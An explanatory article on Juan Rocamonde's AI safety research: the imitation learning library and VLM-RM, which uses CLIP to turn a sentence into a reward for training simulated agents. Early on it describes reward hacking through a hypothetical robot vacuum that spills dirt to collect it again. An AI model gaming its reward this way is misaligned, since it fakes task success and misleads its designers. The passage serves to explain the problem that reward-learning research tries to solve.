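# Juan Rocamonde's work on vision-language models as reward models

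## Rocamonde's career and the imitation library

Juan Rocamonde is a machine-learning researcher and a former research fellow at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. He is lead author of the 2023 paper that introduced VLM-RM, a method for training an agent, such as a simulated robot, from a one-sentence description of the task. The reward comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a caption. He also co-authored imitation, an open-source library of algorithms that learn from people's actions or preferences. Both projects address the practical AI safety problem of telling a machine what to do when nobody can write the task down as a formula.

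### Telling an agent what to do

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, the policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into movements of the wheels and brush. The reward function gives the robot a number at each step, such as one point per gram of dirt picked up. At first the robot moves more or less at random. The training algorithm then increases the probability of movements that led to more points.

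Nothing in that process measures whether the floor is clean. A policy that tips the dustbin onto the carpet and collects the same dirt again earns more points than one that cleans the room once and stops. If the robot ever does this by chance, training will reinforce it. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly on its reward without doing the task its designers intended.

The engineer could subtract points for spilled dirt, but would then have to watch for the next loophole. For many real tasks, such fixes never produce a good reward. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) write in *IMITATION* that a hand-written reward is often difficult or impossible to specify. Even a reward that is easy to specify, such as a point for winning a game, can come so rarely that an RL agent learns nothing from it.

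The owner can communicate the task in other ways. She can steer the robot around the room herself and let an algorithm learn from her demonstrations. She can watch pairs of short clips and pick the better one in each, and an algorithm can use her choices to train a reward model, which supplies the reward in place of a hand-written rule. Or she can use a model that somebody else has already trained on other data to judge from a picture whether the floor looks clean.

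A demonstration requires somebody who can do the task, while a comparison only requires somebody who can recognise good work, though the algorithm may need hundreds of comparisons. A pretrained model may need only a sentence describing the task. None of these options rules out reward hacking, because a learned reward can also be wrong, and mistakes in a neural network are harder to spot than mistakes in a line of code. The imitation library covers demonstrations and comparisons, while VLM-RM relies on a pretrained model.

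### From physics to FAR.AI

There is little public information about Rocamonde's career. According to his FAR.AI profile, he has a bachelor's degree in physics from University College London and a master's degree in mathematics from Cambridge, and did research at Cambridge, Stanford and CERN. The profile describes the fellowship in the past tense and lists two publications, the library paper of September 2022 and the VLM-RM paper of October 2023. The VLM-RM paper also lists a second affiliation for him, "Vertebra".

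Rocamonde's physics work already used machine learning. Physicists have many candidate theories for extending the Standard Model, and each has free parameters, such as the masses of new particles. A program called Contur simulates the collisions that a theory predicts at one setting of its parameters and checks them against published measurements from the Large Hadron Collider. Each setting takes about an hour of computing, so running a fine grid over several parameters is impractical. *Picking the low-hanging fruit* (Rocamonde, Corpe and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Contur Oracle, which simulates a few points and predicts the rest. It uses a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to sort every point on the grid into one of three classes according to how strongly the data exclude it. Contur then simulates the points where the vote is most evenly split, the forest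 trains again, and the cycle repeats. For a dark-matter model with five free parameters, the grid had 400,000 points and would have taken nearly half a million hours to run. The Oracle met its stopping conditions after just over 25,000 points, or 6.3% of the grid. Because the full grid was too large to run, the team tested the Oracle on simulated points held back for that purpose. On those points, 90% of its predicted exclusions were right (its precision), and it found 92% of the true exclusions (its recall). On three smaller models, where the team had run every point, the Oracle needed only a fifth of the grid to reach at least 99% on both measures.

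### Seven algorithms behind one interface

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2019) announced the imitation library on 5 July 2019 as the work of Steven Wang, Adam Gleave and Sam Toyer. Rocamonde did not start the library, which at that time offered a few imitation algorithms in common use at the centre, notably GAIL and AIRL. It had seven algorithms by the time of the 2022 paper, and the most useful way to distinguish them is by what they learn from.

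Five of them learn from a fixed stock of demonstrations:

- Behavioral cloning (BC) trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. It is simple, but small mistakes carry the agent into situations the expert never met, where it has nothing to copy.
- Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) lets the agent practise. A second network, the discriminator, learns to classify behaviour as the expert's or the agent's, and the agent earns reward when the discriminator takes its behaviour for the expert's.
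- Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) works like GAIL, with a discriminator whose structure allows researchers to extract a reward function after training.
- Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MCE IRL) finds a reward that would make the expert's behaviour likely while assuming as little else as possible. The library's version only works where one can list all the states in a table.
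- The density-based method rewards the agent for being in situations that are common in the demonstrations.

DAgger needs an expert that is available during training. The agent acts, the expert supplies the right action for the situations the agent reached, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. This directly addresses the weakness of behavioral cloning. The remaining algorithm is deep RL from human preferences, which Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. It learns a reward model from comparisons between short pieces of behaviour.

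All seven algorithms inherit from a common base class, so a researcher can run them with much the same commands and change the network or RL algorithm without editing the imitation code. Earlier implementations often built the imitation method into one RL algorithm, so switching to a newer one required substantial rewriting. Gleave and colleagues compared the library with six alternatives, most of which offered one or two algorithms. The original GAIL and AIRL code had not changed in more than four years. The developers of Stable-Baselines3, a popular RL library, dropped their own imitation algorithms in favour of the imitation library, and their documentation page, *Imitation Learning*, directs users to it.

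Gleave and colleagues intended the library mainly as a source of baselines, the older methods against which researchers measure new ones. If a researcher's version of the old method has a bug or a badly chosen setting, her new method can look better only because of that flaw, and she publishes an improvement that does not exist. She also has little reason to look for the bug. Small implementation details can considerably change how well imitation algorithms perform, so even careful researchers can make this mistake. To guard against it, Gleave and colleagues provided a benchmark and automated tests that run 98% of the code. The benchmark matters more than the test coverage, since a test can run a line of code without showing that the whole algorithm learns anything.

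### How comparisons become a reward

Preference comparison runs in a loop. The agent acts for a while, then the code cuts its behaviour into fragments of equal length (100 steps by default) and pairs them up. A judge picks the better fragment of each pair, the reward model trains on the choices, and the agent trains on the updated reward.

The fitting step needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. Let R(A) be the sum of the rewards that the model currently assigns to the steps of fragment A, and R(B) the same sum for fragment B. In its default setting, the code in imitation's *preference comparisons* module computes

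P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Equal sums give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A pulls ahead.

Suppose the model gives A a total of 3 and B a total of 1. The formula then gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the judge's choice. If the judge picks A, the loss is about 0.13 and the model barely changes, with the gap between the two totals widening slightly. If the judge picks B, the loss is about 2.13 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient about seven times as large. Over many comparisons, the rewards approach the values that best predict the judge's choices.

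The predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the two fragments' total rewards. Because the fragments have equal length, adding 5 to the reward of every step raises both totals equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The comparisons therefore cannot determine the reward's zero point. This is harmless if all episodes have the same length. But if an episode can end early, for example when a walking robot falls over, an agent with positive rewards gains simply by staying upright, and an agent with negative rewards gains by falling quickly. By default, the library raises an error when it detects episodes of different lengths, and its documentation warns that such episodes can seriously confound evaluation.

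The documentation for imitation's *Preference Comparisons* lists synthetic preferences as the only available option. The program, not a person, makes each choice, based on the environment's true reward. This is convenient for research because it takes few resources and the right answer is known. However, the library's standard set-up leaves out anything specific to human judgement, such as fatigue or being fooled by a camera angle. The documentation's short example trains an agent to swing up a pendulum from 200 such comparisons.

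Users can also train several reward networks at once and ask for comparisons on the pairs where the networks disagree most. The Contur Oracle uses the same active-learning idea of collecting labels, which are hard to obtain, where the model is least sure.

### The benchmark

Gleave and colleagues tested the library on five simulated bodies: Ant, Half Cheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker. They trained each algorithm five times per environment, from different random seeds, and collected about 50 episodes from each run. They configured the environments so that episodes never end early.

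The raw returns are hard to compare, since each environment has its own scale. It helps to set a random policy at 0 and the expert at 1. On Ant, the random policy gets −356 and the expert 2,408, so GAIL's 2,126 becomes (2,126 + 356) / (2,408 + 356), or 0.90. The same calculation for every result gives:

| Algorithm | Ant | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
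| AIRL | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| BC | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| DAgger | 0.97 | 1.19 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The authors describe these scores as expert-level, except for AIRL on Ant and Walker and DAgger on Hopper. That is a little generous to behavioral cloning, which stays around 0.85 on two of the five environments. The low scores for AIRL on Ant and DAgger on Hopper are not due to unlucky seeds. DAgger's raw return on Hopper, for example, is 442 with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 9, so it performs about equally badly on every run.

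The cause of these failures is less clear. The original AIRL paper did not test Walker and the original DAgger paper did not test Hopper, so Gleave and colleagues suggest that the algorithms may simply perform poorly in those environments. The AIRL paper did report success on Ant, but only on a customised version.

Later results in imitation's *Benchmark Summary* make the first explanation look weaker for DAgger and suggest that the standard Ant was not the obstacle for AIRL. Over ten runs on newer versions of the environments, AIRL reaches 0.98 on Ant and DAgger 1.01 on Hopper. Better settings are a plausible cause, since the developers tuned them before the first stable release. The Hopper comparison is unreliable, though, because a return of about 204 now matches the expert, while the old expert got 2,631, so the task or its scoring must have changed. Returns on Ant stayed on about the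 same scale. AIRL is still weak on Walker at 0.46, and its Half Cheetah score dropped from 0.99 to 0.63.

The Ant result illustrates the baseline problem. A researcher who used the library's AIRL on Ant as a baseline in 2022 could have beaten it with almost any method.

The results table covers four of the seven algorithms, and the later summary covers the same four. MCE IRL could not have run on these bodies, because their states do not fit in a table. The density method and preference comparison could have run on them. Leaving out preference comparison is the more serious omission, because it is the library's only method for learning from judgements instead of demonstrations. An undated listing, Ecosyste.ms' *HumanCompatibleAI/imitation issues and pull requests*, shows a proposed code change titled "PC Benchmarks" still open about a year after it was submitted.

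### What Rocamonde contributed

The paper has ten authors and marks the first three, Gleave, Mohammad Taufeeque and Rocamonde, as equal contributors. According to the contribution statement, Gleave managed the project, Taufeeque ran the benchmarks, Wang was the main developer of the original code and Erik Jenner wrote the first version of preference comparison. Rocamonde edited the manuscript, added support for the type checker MyPy and made other minor code improvements.

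The commit history fits that description. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists 20 of *imitation*'s 657 commits as his, compared with 258 for Wang and 166 for Gleave. Commits are a crude measure, since one can contain a typo fix or a month's work. Still, the library is poor evidence of Rocamonde's own ideas about rewards, because the algorithms came from other researchers and he mostly made the code more reliable.

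Python normally lets a programmer pass any kind of object to any function, so a mistake may not show up until the program fails, which in RL may be hours into a training run. With type annotations, the programmer declares what each function accepts and returns. MyPy, a type checker, reads the code without running it and flags places where the declarations conflict, such as where a function that needs a number may receive nothing.

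The library's types, for example, distinguish trajectories that include the environment's true rewards from those that don't. The synthetic judge needs the true rewards, so if a programmer passes it a trajectory without them, the type checker can catch the mistake before an experiment starts.

Type checking misses many errors. If R(A) and R(B) are swapped in the preference formula, the reward model learns the opposite of what the judge prefers, but the types are still correct because both values are numbers. Catching an error like this takes a test or a benchmark. Ordinary type annotations also do not usually track an array's dimensions, so the preference code checks those at runtime.

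### Releases and maintenance

The first tagged version of imitation, v0.1.0, came out in May 2020 with prototypes of four algorithms. Version 0.2.0 moved the code to PyTorch in March 2021. Version 0.3.0 added preference comparison on 26 July 2022, and v0.3.1 followed three days later. The developers credit Rocamonde in the *Release Notes* with documentation and other fixes in v0.3.1. Version 0.4.0, released on 17 July 2023, added more type annotations for MyPy.

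The first stable release, v1.0.0, is dated 31 October 2023. It switched the library to Gymnasium, the successor to the Gym interface for simulated environments, and added a beta version of an eighth algorithm, soft Q imitation learning. Releases then slowed, and v1.0.1 came more than fourteen months later, on 7 January 2025, according to both Ecosyste.ms and RepositoryStats. Its main change, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of imitation*, was a fix for a bug on machines with more than one computing device.

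That was also the day of the last code change in the Ecosyste.ms data, which run to the end of August 2025. In the preceding year, users had opened nine issues, one of which was closed, and none of the three proposed code changes had been merged. The owners had not archived the repository, and people were still downloading the library about 3,900 times a month from Python's main package index. The imitation documentation still describes the library as "in active development". Judging by the 2025 figures, that is out of date, and anyone who uses the library as a baseline will probably have to fix some problems without help.

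## How VLM-RM turns a sentence into a reward

VLM-RM takes its reward from a pretrained vision-language model (VLM), which processes images and text. The user's sentence, or prompt, can be as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues introduced the method in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and tested it on two textbook control problems and a simulated humanoid.

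### Authors and publication

Rocamonde contributed much more to this paper than to the imitation library. According to the contribution statement, he designed and built the experimental infrastructure, ran most of the experiments, analysed the results and wrote large parts of the text. Ethan Perez of Anthropic made the original proposal and advised on the research direction. David Lindner of ETH Zurich led the project and ran the early humanoid experiments. Victoriano Montesinos of Vertebra parallelised rendering and training, which let the team use larger CLIP models, and carried out the human evaluations. Elvis Nava of the ETH AI Center advised on experiment design, ran some of the experiments and helped write the paper.

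The paper came out in October 2023. Rocamonde and colleagues gave a talk on it at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on decision making, and ICLR published it in 2024. NeurIPS and ICLR are leading machine-learning conferences.

In *VLM-RM*, FAR.AI's blog post about the paper, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) call the method a toy model of alignment schemes in which one pretrained model oversees another. Researchers had mostly studied such schemes on language tasks, whereas VLM-RM involves images and movement. They warn against relying on this basic scheme alone to align powerful AI systems.

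### How CLIP compares a picture with a sentence

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a long list of numbers and a text encoder that turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Researchers call such a list an embedding and treat it as a vector, an arrow in a space with many dimensions.

Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step compares every image with every text in a batch of N pairs. It then adjusts the image and text encoders to raise the similarity of the N real pairs and lower it for the N² − N wrong ones. A batch of 32,768 pairs gives over a billion wrong pairings per step.

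The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x·y is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, the cosine equals the dot product.

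In its basic form, VLM-RM sets the reward for a state to the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of the task sentence and its embedding of a picture of that state. VLM-RM uses CLIP zero-shot, meaning that CLIP gets no further training on examples of the task.

Scoring an RL agent's images is also harder than the task CLIP was trained on. The wrong captions in a training batch mostly belong to quite different pictures, so an encoder can do well by telling apart broad subjects such as dogs and bridges. An RL agent produces thousands of nearly identical pictures of the same body against the same background, and the reward has to rank them by small differences in posture. CLIP's training does not guarantee that it will rank such similar images sensibly.

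A reward based on one still picture also limits the choice of task. A single frame can show kneeling but not walking backwards, because a frame of walking backwards can look just like one of walking forwards. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore considered only tasks that consist of reaching a goal state, and suggested using video encoders to overcome this limit.

### Earlier attempts

Researchers had tried using CLIP as a reward before 2023, but results with plain text were poor. In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) used CLIP to rank recorded frames of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen by their similarity to a goal, then counted how many of the top 25 showed the goal. CLIP got 90.8% right when the goal was a picture of the same kitchen and 9.8% when it was a sentence, slightly worse than the 11.4% expected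 from picking frames at random. Most of that 9.8% came from one door-opening task, and CLIP scored zero on two of the six tasks.

The closest predecessor to VLM-RM is *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, 2022). Its simplest reward was the dot product of CLIP's embeddings of the goal text and the current image, almost the same as the basic VLM-RM reward. An agent trained with this reward balanced a double pendulum slightly better than one trained on a hand-written reward. The reward failed on all three robot-arm tasks: pushing one puck close to another, stacking a block, and placing a block to the right of another. Mahmoudieh and colleagues attributed these failures to CLIP's inability to distinguish spatial relationships between objects.

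They responded by training a new reward model on pictures of the robot's surroundings. They collected images while the arm moved at random, used CLIP to locate each object, and applied geometric rules to write captions, such as one describing a block as "on top of" another. A CLIP-style model trained on those captions worked as well on the three tasks as a reward with access to the objects' true positions. The captions required no human labour, but the user had to name the objects in advance, choose suitable camera angles and train a model for each new setting.

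Other groups used even more task-specific data. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a CLIP-style reward for Minecraft on 640,000 video clips with matching transcripts. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) trained Flamingo, a VLM that can answer questions about images, on human annotations to judge whether an agent had succeeded. They did not use these detectors to train agents, as Rocamonde and colleagues point out, so it remained unclear how reliable the detectors would be once an agent was trained to score highly on them.

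VLM-RM dropped the extra training. Its basic reward is nearly the one that had failed for Mahmoudieh and colleagues, so the formula cannot explain its better results. Its humanoid tasks involved the pose of one body rather than spatial relationships between separate objects. Rocamonde and colleagues also used larger CLIP models and more realistic pictures. The two papers share no tasks, so comparing them does not show how much each difference mattered.

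### The training loop

The method changes only the source of the reward and leaves the rest of RL as it was:

1. Before training starts, the text encoder embeds the prompt. The prompt never changes, so this happens once.
2. The agent acts in the simulator. The program saves each step, without a reward for now, in a waiting list.
3. When the list is long enough to make a batch, the program takes the rendered pictures of those states and passes them through the image encoder.
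4. For each picture, the program computes the cosine similarity with the prompt's embedding. That number is the reward.
5. The program moves the steps and their rewards into a replay buffer, a store of past experience.
6. The RL algorithm draws on the buffer to update the policy, and the agent goes back to acting.

Rocamonde and colleagues used two standard algorithms for the last step. Deep Q-Network (DQN) estimates how much future reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate, so it suits problems with few possible actions. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) handles continuous actions, such as how hard to push, and adds a bonus for varied behaviour so the agent keeps exploring. The team used the Stable-Baselines3 implementations of both algorithms and mostly kept the default settings.

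The loop saves human work but uses more computing. Each control experiment ran for 3 million steps, and every step required rendering an image and running it through CLIP. The team split the rendering and CLIP computation across four graphics processors and used a fifth for the RL updates.

CLIP stays fixed while the agent trains, whereas the reward model in preference comparison keeps learning from new choices. If the agent finds a posture that CLIP wrongly scores highly, nothing in the training process corrects the error, and the user will only find out by watching the agent.

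### Goal-baseline regularization

Much of a picture is irrelevant to the task, but details such as the floor, the lighting and the robot's colour still affect the image embedding and therefore the reward. Goal-baseline regularization is an optional step that reduces their influence. The user writes a second, neutral sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". The change from the neutral sentence to the goal sentence then indicates which differences between pictures should affect the reward.

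Let g be the embedding of the goal sentence, b that of the baseline sentence and s that of the picture, each scaled to length 1. The reward is

R(s) = 1 − ½‖α·proj_L(s) + (1 − α)·s − g‖²

L is the line through b and g, and proj_L(s) is the point on that line closest to s. The setting α runs from 0 to 1 and determines how far the formula moves s towards the line before measuring its distance to the goal. The original paper calls L the line "spanned by" b and g, which is ambiguous because two vectors normally span a plane. Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026) reuse the reward in *RMTL* and write it as a projection along g − b, which fits the reading of L as the line through both points.

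With α = 0, the projection drops out and the formula gives plain cosine similarity. Since s and g have length 1,

‖s − g‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖g‖² − 2 s·g = 2 − 2 s·g

and so R(s) = 1 − ½(2 − 2 s·g) = s·g.

A small example with three-number embeddings shows what changes as α rises. Let b = (1, 0, 0) and g = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The third number stands for clutter in the background, which is irrelevant to the task. Now take two states:

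- s₁ = (0.8, 0.36, 0.48), where the agent has made good progress but the picture is cluttered.
- s₂ = (0.96, 0.28, 0), where the agent has made less progress but the picture is clean.

Plain similarity gives s₁ a reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.6 = 0.856. It gives s₂ a reward of 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.936, so the agent would learn to prefer the clean picture.

To measure progress alone, project each state onto the line and ask how far along it lies from b to g. That fraction is

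t = (s − b)·(g − b) / ‖g − b‖²

The direction g − b is (−0.2, 0.6, 0), and its squared length is 0.4. For s₁, t = 0.256 / 0.4 = 0.64, and for s₂, t = 0.176 / 0.4 = 0.44. With α = 1, only this fraction matters, and the reward becomes 1 − ½ × 0.4 × (1 − t)². The order of the two states reverses:

| State | Progress from b to g | Reward, α = 0 | Reward, α = 0.5 | Reward, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
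| s₁ (cluttered) | 64% | 0.856 | 0.945 | 0.974 |
| s₂ (clean) | 44% | 0.936 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The switch happens at an α of about 0.44. The squared distance in the formula is the sum of two parts, one along the line and one at right angles to it. The formula always counts the part along the line in full but multiplies the other part by (1 − α)². At α = 0.5, the clutter in s₁ therefore has a quarter of its original weight.

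Full projection is risky because it reduces each picture to a single number, its position on a line defined by two short sentences. Suppose the 0.48 in s₁ came from the robot toppling over, not from clutter. With α = 1 the reward would still be 0.974, and the agent would have no reason to keep its balance. Rocamonde and colleagues say they cannot be sure that the direction from b to g captures all the relevant information, so they treat α as a setting to adjust. They found that most intermediate values worked better than either 0 or 1. But choosing a good value takes some independent measure of success, which the user may not have for a task defined only by a sentence.

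Cui and colleagues had already tried a similar method, "delta features", which subtracts the embedding of the starting picture from that of the current picture, then compares this change with the change the user wants. For picture goals, this worked better than comparing the raw embeddings. VLM-RM gets its direction from two sentences, so the user needs no example pictures, and α allows a partial correction. Later researchers have kept the idea. Ateş and colleagues set α to 0.9. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar projection to a fine-tuned CLIP, but they consider the original too inflexible for complex tasks.

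### CartPole and MountainCar

Rocamonde and colleagues first tried the method on two problems that already have a true reward, so they could check the results. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The prompt was "pole vertically upright on top of the cart", with "pole and cart" as the baseline. In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to reach a hilltop, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must rock back and forth to gain speed. The prompt was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag", with "a car in the mountain" as the baseline. The researchers used the first prompts they tried.

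They also had to change when episodes end. Standard CartPole stops as soon as the pole falls too far, so an agent could learn to solve the task even if every picture earned the same reward of 1. The imitation library guards against the same problem. Solving the standard version would therefore not have tested CLIP's rewards, so they removed early termination and ran CartPole for a fixed 200 steps per episode.

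In MountainCar, early termination can punish success, because the standard episode ends when the car reaches the flag. Suppose CLIP gave 0.20 per step in the valley and 0.25 at the flag. Over 200 steps, a car that never left the valley would collect 40 points, while one that reached the flag after 100 steps would collect about 20 and then stop earning. The authors made the flag an absorbing state, so the car stays there once it arrives. In this example, the successful car would then collect about 45 points. The change also makes the task a little easier, because the car does not have to learn to stay on the summit.

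A confusing sentence in the paper's appendix says that, in place of termination, the agent receives a negative reward for dropping the pole and a positive one for reaching the flag. Adding those rewards to CLIP's during training would also leak the answer. But in the main text, CLIP's rewards replace the environment's, and the published pseudocode uses CLIP's rewards alone. The appendix sentence most likely describes the true reward that the authors used to check the trained agents.

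On CartPole, CLIP's reward was highest with the pole upright at every value of α, and regularization made little difference. Agents trained on this reward reached 100% success for most values of α. On the original MountainCar, the reward peaked in roughly the right place, but it was so uneven along the way that the authors could not train a successful agent.

They suspected that the graphics were the problem, because the standard MountainCar is a bare line drawing, unlike the photographs and illustrations that make up most of CLIP's training data. When they added realistic textures to the car and the mountain and applied regularization, the reward rose much more smoothly towards the summit, and at high values of α its shape resembled the hill. Agents then reached 100% success for most values of α.

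One sentence was not quite enough to specify the MountainCar task, because somebody also had to change the environment's textures until CLIP could interpret it. Knowing when to stop was easy only because the right answer was already known. A robot with a real camera may avoid this problem, but simulators still have it. In 2026, Ateş and colleagues, using a newer model, gave their simulated robot a bright red cube and a wooden table because VLMs interpreted the raw images poorly.

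## The humanoid experiments: success rates, human judging and model size

CartPole and MountainCar already have reward functions, so they can be solved without CLIP. For their main experiment, Rocamonde and colleagues chose tasks without one, using the standard humanoid in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The environment's built-in task is standing up, and its reward depends on the height of the body's centre of mass. That reward doesn't help train the humanoid to sit in the lotus position.

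The team picked eight poses, described each in one sentence and trained agents with SAC for 10 million steps. Episodes lasted 100 steps, so each agent had about 100,000 attempts. For the reward, the team used cosine similarity from ViT-bigG-14, the largest public CLIP model at the time, without goal-baseline regularization. They tuned the RL settings on kneeling in preliminary runs and then used them for every pose.

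### Eight poses, five successes

Every prompt began with "a humanoid robot". The table gives the rest of each prompt and the share of episodes that a human judge counted as successful.

| Pose | Rest of the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "kneeling" | 100% |
| Lotus position | "seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
| Standing up | "standing up" | 100% |
| Arms raised | "standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
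| Splits | "practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
| Hands on hips | "standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | "standing up on one leg" | 0% |
| Arms crossed | "standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |

These were the first prompts the team tried. For the three poses with success rates below 100%, further work on the prompts and training settings brought no major improvement.

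Rocamonde and colleagues offer a conjecture to explain each failure. They suspect that standing on one leg is very hard or even impossible in this simulator because the humanoid's feet are round. Hands on hips and arms crossed both look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that the CLIP models of the time could not pick up such small differences.

The CLIP explanation fits the successes fairly well, since kneeling, the splits and raised arms all change the body's outline a lot. It doesn't explain why hands on hips worked in almost two thirds of episodes while crossed arms never did. The judging rules may account for some of the gap, because hands that touched without crossing did not count as crossed arms. According to the blog post about the paper, the robot could briefly cross its arms or stand on one leg, but not competently. So its body can probably reach both poses,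 and its round feet would mainly make it hard to stay on one leg.

The team could have tested CLIP directly by labelling pictures of the standing robot with and without crossed arms, then checking whether it scored the crossed arms higher. If it did, the RL training would be at fault. The paper reports this kind of comparison only for kneeling.

### Changing the scene

As with MountainCar, the team made the scene more realistic, this time by recolouring the robot and the background. They also replaced the standard camera, which follows the robot, with a fixed one that looks slightly downwards, because the moving camera could make some poses impossible to judge. They measured the effect of these changes on kneeling:

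| Textures | Camera | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| New | Original | 91% |
| New | New | 100% |

The textures made most of the difference. The team did not report results for the new camera with the old textures, so the camera's effect on its own is unknown.

Other researchers reused the modified scene's textures and camera angle in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) to help their image encoder on tasks in which the humanoid copies arm movements from a short video.

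### One judge and a hundred episodes

The poses have no true reward to check against, so one of the authors judged success by eye. They watched 100 episodes per pose and estimated how many of the 100 steps in each episode met a written criterion. Kneeling, for example, required both knees on the floor and no loss of balance. An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the steps.

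The judge scored each episode as having 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 successful steps. The main text counts an episode with 50 successful steps as a success, while a caption in the appendix counts only those with more than 50. The 64% success rate for hands on hips may therefore depend on which rule the team applied.

All 100 episodes for a pose came from a single trained agent. The team ran the training from four random seeds, saved a checkpoint every 128,000 steps and evaluated the one with the highest CLIP reward out of roughly 300. This selection was fair in one respect, because it used only CLIP's scores, which any user of the method would have. But a success rate of 100% measures how consistently the chosen agent performs, not how many of the four training runs worked.

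For that agent, 100 episodes is a reasonable sample. An agent with a true success rate of 97% would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 100 times in a row. For hands on hips, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Neither figure accounts for mistakes by the judge, who had a stake in the result, and no second judge checked the labels. Rocamonde and colleagues call their protocol very basic and possibly biased. On the project's website, they warn that the numbers "might be misleading", so they provide videos.

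The half-episode rule is also lenient, since a robot that kneels for 60 steps and then topples over still counts as a success. After the team posted its results on the discussion forum LessWrong, a reader noticed that the robots usually fell over after reaching the pose and asked whether the reward applied only at one particular moment. Lindner replied that the agents receive a reward at every step and that falling over was "definitely not what we want". He blamed the RL training more than the reward model. CLIP's reward typically drops when the robot falls, so an agent that stayed in position would have scored higher than the ones the team trained.

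Lindner added that starting with short episodes and gradually lengthening them made the agents fall less. The team left this out of the final experiments to show that the method worked with off-the-shelf algorithms.

The falls may be partly due to how heavily the team discounted future rewards. They trained with SAC using a discount factor of 0.95 per step, so a reward 20 steps away has 36% of its full weight and one 50 steps away has 8%. An agent trained this way has little reason to give up reward now to avoid a fall much later.

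### Measuring a reward without training an agent

Watching episodes is slow, and when an agent fails, viewers can't tell whether the reward or the training was at fault. The team therefore also used EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance, which can be computed without training an agent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It ranges from 0, for two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour, to 1, for two that are exact opposites.

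Two reward functions can differ and still make the same behaviour optimal. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, and neither does adding a bonus for entering a state and deducting it when the agent leaves. EPIC removes such bonuses, then measures the correlation ρ between the two reward functions over a sample of situations. Doubling the rewards doesn't affect ρ, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

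For the humanoid poses, the first step is trivial. Both CLIP's reward and the human label depend only on the state the robot has reached, so removing the bonuses just subtracts a constant, and correlation ignores constants. What remains is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

A correlation of 0.6 gives a distance of √0.2, or 0.45, and a correlation of 0.9 gives √0.05, or 0.22. With no correlation, the distance is 0.71.

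The human label is 1 for a picture that shows the pose and 0 for one that doesn't. Let p be the share of pictures that show the pose, m₁ CLIP's average reward for those pictures, m₀ its average for the rest, and σ the standard deviation of its reward over all the pictures. Then

ρ = √(p(1 − p)) × (m₁ − m₀) / σ

EPIC distance measures the gap between CLIP's average scores for the two groups of pictures, relative to the overall spread of its scores. If half the pictures show kneeling, a gap of 1.2 standard deviations gives ρ = 0.6, and a gap of 1.8 gives ρ = 0.9. If only a tenth do, a gap of 1.2 gives ρ = 0.36 and a distance of 0.57. Distances from different sets of pictures are therefore not directly comparable.

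Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward function. For the humanoid, the limit is too loose to help. With a discount factor of 0.95, a robot that holds its pose forever earns at most 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 points, but if half the sample shows the pose, the formula in the proof puts the limit at 50 points or more at a distance of 0.22. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis that Gleave co-wrote, shows that EPIC provides neither an upper nor a lower limit when the loss is defined more broadly, to cover all pairs of policies and not only optimal ones.

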